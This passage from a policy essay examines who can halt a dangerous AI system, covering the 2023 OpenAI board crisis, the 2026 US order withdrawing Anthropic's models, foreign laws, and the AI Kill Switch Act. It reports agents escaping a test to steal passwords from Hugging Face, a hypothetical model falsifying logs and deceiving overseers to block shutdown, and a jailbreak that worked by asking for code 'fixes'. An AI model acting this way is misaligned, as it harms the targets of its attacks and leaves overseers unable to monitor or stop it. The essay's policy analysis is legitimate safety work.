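OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. If the directors had acted because they thought a model was dangerous, the episode would be close to a failed shutdown. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that nothing Altman had done obliged them to remove him. They had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

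In a deposition exchange that Heath reproduces, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Three were about safety reviews. Altman had told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had passed review when, in her account, not all of them had. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a review, and he had misreported the legal department's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed one. The other three were his delay in adding a safety expert to the board, his failure to tell directors before ChatGPT's release, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave.

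The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. The directors no longer trusted what Altman told them about safety checks, but they did not allege that any particular model was about to cause harm. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single act. Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

The review has weaknesses. WilmerHale produced no written report, and six people involved in the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine. Taylor and Summers supervised it, and McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. But the former directors' testimony supports the lawyers on the point that matters most for shutdowns, which is that nobody was trying to stop a model.

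### From a failed dismissal to a failed shutdown

Many people drew a lesson about shutdowns anyway. The columnist Ezra Klein opened The New York Times' *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* with the old fear of a machine that nobody can turn off, and Picciano, in *Ezra Klein on AI*, reduces the column's message to the absence of an "off switch". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive.
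2. When it did so, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors took their side.
3. The board therefore could not sustain its decision.
4. A shutdown would anger the same people, so a board could not sustain a shutdown either.

The board's legal right to dismiss Altman is not in serious doubt, since even the lawyers working for the new board confirmed it. The employee revolt is also well documented, but signing a letter is easier than resigning. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign", and nobody knows how many would have left. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable because it removed most of the risk of quitting.

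Altman's dismissal stood for four days, and three directors were still resisting after almost the whole company had turned against them. They gave way because the alternative appeared to be the end of OpenAI. A board willing to accept that outcome might have sustained its decision, and Toner's remark about the mission suggests that at least one director had thought about it.

The argument is weakest where it applies the lesson of a dismissal to a shutdown. A dismissal has to last indefinitely, but an emergency shutdown may need to last only hours or days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did much of their damage inside the company in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop them. An order that stayed in force for four days would have given staff time to end the test runs, cancel the stolen passwords and work out what had happened. The 2023 board kept its decision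 in force for as long as many emergencies would require.

However, Altman ceased to be chief executive once four directors signed a document, whereas a shutdown order has no effect until someone operating the system carries it out. By Monday almost every employee had declared the directors unfit to oversee the company, and a board in that position could not count on an engineer to switch off a model at its request. During a shutdown, the chief executive would also normally still be in office, and might be telling the same engineer to leave the model running.

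Halting a model may stir less personal feeling than dismissing a popular leader. Altman could call his colleagues, negotiate with Nadella and offer people jobs at another firm. A test run has no such following, and stopping it puts nobody's job at risk. Second Thoughts notes that Microsoft switched off a chatbot 16 hours after releasing it, because Twitter users had learned to make it produce objectionable content. The company's fortunes did not depend on that experiment. But shutting down the model behind ChatGPT would cut off paying customers and threaten the value of OpenAI's shares. The company was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to KTVU, so employees and investors would have even more reason to resist now than in 2023.

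An emergency would also give the board evidence to show people. In 2023 the signatories complained that the directors had produced none for their allegations. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a board could point to logs and to a company whose servers the agents had entered. But evidence tends to be weakest at the start of an emergency, when a shutdown would do the most good. A director who demanded a shutdown on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that none was needed, would have had little more evidence to offer sceptical colleagues than the board had in 2023.

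A mass resignation would harm a shutdown less than it harmed the dismissal. One commenter on the forum post *Why can't you just turn it off?* asks why mass departures would be bad if the aim is to stop the work, especially if the people driving the risky behaviour are the most likely to leave. The commenter accepts that they would probably recreate the danger elsewhere, but expects the move to slow them down. In 2023, moving might not have slowed them much. Microsoft had the computers, broad rights to OpenAI's technology and a standing offer of jobs, so the same people could perhaps have kept running a model there after the board halted it.

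Altman's dismissal is good evidence that a board would probably face a similar revolt if it halted a company's main product for a long time, against the chief executive's wishes and without evidence that the staff accept. The episode is poor evidence about a short halt to a test run that has visibly gone wrong, which management may well support.

### What a board would need beforehand

The 2023 directors learned about the company largely by accident. Toner found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley heard about the unreviewed test in India from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning the test.

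When the directors finally received a detailed case against Altman, most of it was second-hand. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati and had not checked her information with the other people he named, because it "didn't occur" to him. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". A board would have no time to investigate further during an emergency, so it would need the facts directly, for instance from the monitoring team or from outside evaluators with a duty to call a director. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which may alert a board to misconduct over weeks but is unlikely to help when an escaped agent must be stopped immediately.

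The board would also need a reason that it could give to staff within the first hour. In 2023, the board said Altman was "not consistently candid" but gave employees nothing they could check, and in the absence of details, his supporters described the dismissal as a coup. Directors could agree before any shutdown to disclose what the system did, how much of it they have stopped, and when they will review the decision. They could leave out details that would help an attacker and still say more than the 2023 board did.

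The dismissal also raises the question of who gives the order if the chief executive refuses. In its announcement the board expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati, but she turned against its decision within two days. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not see that her own support would do that. In Toner's words, she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman at the trial but described them as complaints about management. Either way, the directors had wrongly assumed that because she complained about Altman, she would support them. Anyone who would stand in for the chief executive in a shutdown should have agreed to the job beforehand, knowing what it might involve, and should be someone whose instructions the engineers already follow.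 Shear, who arrived from outside the company on a Sunday night, did not have that standing with the engineers.

Secrecy made it hard for the directors to prepare Microsoft. Sutskever feared that Altman would hear of the plan, and consulting Nadella might have alerted him. A board planning for shutdowns can instead negotiate with its computing supplier years before any emergency, with the chief executive's full knowledge. It could ask the supplier to halt specified systems on the board's instruction, to keep them off until the board agrees otherwise, and not to run the same model under its own licence in the meantime. The supplier would want limits in return, since its own customers may depend on the model. Without such an agreement, the supplier decides for itself whether to support the board.

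OpenAI's structure has changed since 2023, and not all of the changes make the board more independent. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes. These directors probably know more about the business than their predecessors did. A committee of the Foundation's board now has a legally backed power to block releases, but directors who halted a profitable model would be acting against the short-term interests of a company they also direct.

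Finally, somebody has to be able to carry out the order. Nothing in the testimony or the review suggests that the 2023 directors could have stopped a model themselves, and by Monday almost no employees were still willing to act for them. A board needs at least two or three named people with working access, on different shifts. Their jobs should formally require them to carry out a board order, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss them for obeying it. Directors do not need to hold the passwords themselves, and most would not know how to use them.

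## What governments can order today

If a company's executives and directors leave a dangerous system running, a government may want to stop it. The US government did this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It used an export law because it had no law written for halting AI. Several other governments do have such laws, though most are better suited to product recalls than to emergencies.

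### The order of 12 June 2026

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure firms. It released Fable to the public on 9 June behind filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

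On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". It gave no details. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

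The 90-minute deadline came by phone, hours before any legal order. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either model available to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government seems to have intended this. On a call that evening, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could no longer have the model out, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

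The letter did not describe the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), however, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

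Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review it for security issues but repaired it when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts, partly by hand. Moussouris told Axios that defenders need AI models to do this. If her description is complete, the government's response was disproportionate, but officials have not published the evidence they relied on.

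The order also cut off people working on security. Mythos users had been searching for vulnerabilities in their own systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. Zvi quotes reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and that the US government refused.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but it wanted this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the leading developers could release almost nothing. Zvi considers the order absurd but thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government first asked and argued afterwards. That rule is sensible for a short stop, but harder to accept when the government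 has given neither reasons nor an end date.

### Whether export law covered the models

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

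Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence use by anyone from specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

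The harder problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" only if it amounts to a "release". Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

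The government could respond that foreign users might copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models, not particular answers.

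The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Such cases face a further obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Companies also have commercial reasons to obey a doubtful order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing a public share sale, which open hostility with the administration could have disrupted.

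Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for most emergencies. It governs who may receive a technology, not whether a system may run. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were running on OpenAI's own machines in a test with no customers, so a ban on foreign access would have done little to stop them.

### The return of the models and the delay of GPT-5.6

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Before that, according to Perez, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak.

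Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Bove adds that Anthropic will let federal authorities test new models before release. It will also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Such a scale could help define a trigger condition, which the June order lacked.

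While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI objected publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

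This was a withheld release, not a shutdown, and OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began in August 2024. An executive order signed in early June 2026 acknowledges the risks of advanced AI and of agents but does not specify who may order a halt. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

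Still, OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused an informal request. One person familiar with the June order described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company's lawyers can't easily tell from this who in Washington may demand a shutdown, or on what evidence.

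### The European Union's four kinds of stop

The EU's AI Act is much more explicit, giving separate roles to the person supervising a system, the organisation using it, national authorities and the European Commission. Not all of these roles apply yet.

| Articles | Who acts | What they may or must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar | Postponed |
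| 26 | The deployer | Must suspend use if the system may present a risk, and notify the provider and the authorities | Postponed |
| 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | May require correction, withdrawal or recall, and may impose a provisional ban | In application since August 2026, with few high-risk duties to enforce |
| 93 | The Commission | May request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In application since August 2026 |

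The first two roles concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The provider must design the system so that the overseer can stop it in a safe state. The deployer must choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job. This is one of the few rules anywhere that link the ability to stop a system to the authority to do so. Both duties were due to begin in August 2026. Under a timetable that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May, they will not bind anyone until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

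National authorities have powers like those of product safety inspectors. If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system. If another member state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Until the high-risk duties begin, however, authorities can mostly enforce only the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules.

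The European Commission has the closest thing to a shutdown power over models like Claude or GPT. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

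None of this requires anyone to act within hours. The Act also generally doesn't cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would be a weak basis for stopping an internal experiment with an unreleased model. A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap by asking providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the code's deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, although the attack by OpenAI's agents was over by the fifth day after it began.

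### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has a provision better suited to an emergency. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization uses the term "emergency shutdown" for stopping an AI service from outside. The head of a central government agency may ask a company for one to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason to refuse. The law specifies in advance who can trigger a shutdown and under what condition, which the American order did not. But the condition is narrow. For example, agents stealing passwords from another firm's servers do not obviously threaten anyone's life or body. Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to stop violating that act, but only after an investigation has found a violation.

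Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system, without waiting for officials to contact them, and must inform the authorities. The authorities may also demand a suspension, withdrawal or reassessment when necessary. The law allows at least a year to bring systems already in use into compliance.

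China treats AI emergencies as part of its general system for disasters. In February 2025 the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
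4. recovery and reconstruction.

A national standards committee, TC260, applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also say providers should prepare before an emergency, act quickly when one occurs, and assess their own response afterwards. The guidelines are recommendations to companies and do not give officials control of a model.

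Under China's binding Interim Measures of August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law also lets officials temporarily limit network communications in a particular region during a major public security incident, with the State Council's approval. Together, these rules give Chinese officials considerable power over public AI services, but the Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company is only testing internally.

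Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety frameworks like those of American companies. Their proposal mainly concerns the first two phases. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit losses. A shutdown belongs to the third phase, for which the American frameworks contain little that China could copy.

### American state laws and the forty instruments

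California and New York have laws about the most advanced AI, but both rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

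Neither law lets the official who receives a report order the company to stop. A report may still prompt a phone call, and the company can be penalized for filing a false report or failing to file one. But an official in Sacramento who learned within 24 hours that an agent had escaped would have to persuade the company to halt it or find another law that allowed such an order.

Perez surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding rules on stopping AI. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve, or when a system may start again. Perez also found that the US Congress has not created a federal regime for stopping AI, and that state statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, has not become law.

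The number seven is easy to misread in either direction. A binding rule can require a company to build in a stop button without giving any public official the right to press it. The June order rested on general export law, so a survey of AI instruments cannot show everything a government might try.

### How far American regulators can go without a court

US regulators outside AI have very different powers to stop dangerous work. A federal labour inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the workers and urge the employer to remove it, but cannot close the site. The Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one without first hearing the employer, but that order lasts at most five days.

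Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency normally goes to court to stop pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect the public, the agency can issue its own order. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days, unless the agency files a lawsuit within that time to keep it in force longer. Mine inspectors can act even faster. An inspector who finds an imminent danger underground orders people out of the affected area immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterwards.

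An agency that issues permits can also suspend them. California's motor vehicle department did this to Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Developers of advanced AI models need no comparable permit. Other remedies, such as recalls, may leave the product in use. When the federal road safety regulator had Tesla recall two million cars over their Autosteer feature, the company sent a software update that added more driver alerts, and according to Perez, every car stayed on the road.

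The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent, and in 2021 the commission ordered it to delete the model and the face data. A later court order in a case brought by the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Perez notes that both orders have a weakness because the commission depends on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything. Copying a model's weights takes little time, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a copy survives. These cases also began long after the companies had collected the data.

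Courts can block a regulator's order as well as issue one at its request. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later found was not contempt. An AI regulator that halted every model of a certain size after one accident could expect a similar challenge. A regulator seeking an injunction also has to show that irreparable harm is likely, since the Supreme Court has held that a possibility is not enough. Early in an AI incident, the regulator may be able to show only that such harm is possible. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can ground a type of aircraft by their own order before anyone has established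 why it crashed.

The environmental agency's power seems best suited to AI, because officials can act on early evidence but must defend the decision before a judge to keep it in force. No American agency has that power over AI models as such. The June letter took effect as quickly as an environmental order, but it had no expiry date, and the government did not have to justify it in court.

### Why officials could not simply cut the power

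*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to a building where an AI model runs. Officials might turn to this option if no one has a legal right to halt the model itself.

They focus on a moderately dangerous system because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a shared data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted model. Over several weeks, the adapted model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false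 logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than the giant data centres where companies develop their models. Officials could then ask the data centre's operator to switch off the equipment, but the operator might be unwilling or impossible to reach. If private firms refuse, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route, though getting one takes time. Officials could instead try to cut the building's internet connections, but they would have to reach every network provider, and the legal powers to compel those providers are untested or badly suited to this.

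Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may have no effect at first, because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper treats the grid as a weak backstop, to try only after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, a shutdown of the model, a shutdown of the facility and compelled network disconnection have failed. A capable agent might make several of these fail together, for instance by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown while tampering with the systems that would carry it out.

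The analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly move to other computers. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop one that can. For the cases in between, Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Officials could start some of the practical work without new legislation, such as finding out which companies run advanced models in which buildings, who answers the phone there at night, and how to shut off the backup generators.

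## Bills and recommendations that would give governments a shutdown power

In the summer of 2026, officials had no law written for halting AI. Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento have proposed such laws, but none is in force. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July.

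### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It binds a company that operates such a system, offers it to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only uses its models internally is therefore exempt, as is one in its first year of sales. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, whose adapted model breaks into hospitals, would probably be exempt too. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and could widen them.

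Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The ability to suspend only some users might prevent a repeat of 12 June, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

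An emergency order would require a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
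- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, which lets the Secretary act early but also makes the trigger condition very broad. Models quite often pursue goals nobody intended, and the fourth kind, read literally, would cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes. The main protection against overreaction is that the measures ordered must be proportionate to the incident.

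However, nothing counts as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have a case like this in mind.

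*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over Anthropic's models, but it is doubtful that the bill would have covered either. In June, officials had a demonstration of a jailbreak but no publicly known damage, which does not clearly fit any of the four kinds. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in support of the bill that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". However, the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the controls that companies might have to build, and an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened.

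### Who would decide, and how a company could appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto an order, so this is not a two-person rule. The Secretary also would not have to ask the company to act voluntarily first.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how it has run. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The cybersecurity agency would verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The Secretary would have to report the incident and the measures to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline. Non-public information from companies would be exempt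 from freedom of information laws, so the public might not learn much more about the reasons for an order than it did in June.

After a hearing, companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would total $7.3 billion a year, which would ruin many companies, though the largest might be able to afford it. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

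An order stays in force while the company asks the Secretary to reconsider it. The company has 48 hours to petition, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer in time, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving it. The bill does not suspend the order during the court case either, although the judges presumably could under their ordinary powers.

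A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show before it may restart the system. The company would have to go to court to get the order lifted. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency must itself go to court to keep its emergency orders in force beyond 60 days.

### California's vetoed bill and its new recommendations

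California's legislature approved a shutdown bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control, and to write down the conditions in which it would do so. According to the legislature's digest of the bill, a board would have had to approve regulations before they took effect. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have gone to court over an imminent threat to public safety.

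OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. Hugging Face did too (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Critics said the bill threatened innovation and that some of its requirements were technically infeasible. Elon Musk and two former OpenAI employees supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. A report on AI policy that California published in June 2025 did not mention a kill switch.

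Newsom changed his position after the incidents of summer 2026. In September he signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

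California published its recommendations on 18 November. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore still have the first chance to shut the system down. The state's report describes several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days, and would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

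| Proposal | Who orders | On what evidence | What is stopped | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The model's output, some or all access to it, or the whole system | No limit | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Conditions the developer has written down, or an imminent threat to public safety | Training and all copies the developer controls | No fixed limit | The courts |
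| California's recommendations (November 2026) | State officials, if the company refuses to act | An emergency, which the legislature would have to define | Dangerous models | For the legislature to decide | For the legislature to decide |

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation.

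### The prospects in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If that fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party takes control of the House in January.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch. The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted.

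Three broader proposals would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would give officials more information about a model before anything goes wrong, which the AI Kill Switch Act does little to provide.

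The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's plans. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. Shutdown orders are not on that list, but a state that could not demand prompt incident reports would have trouble knowing when to issue one. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws where they protect people better than the federal rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

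### The case for letting a government order the shutdown

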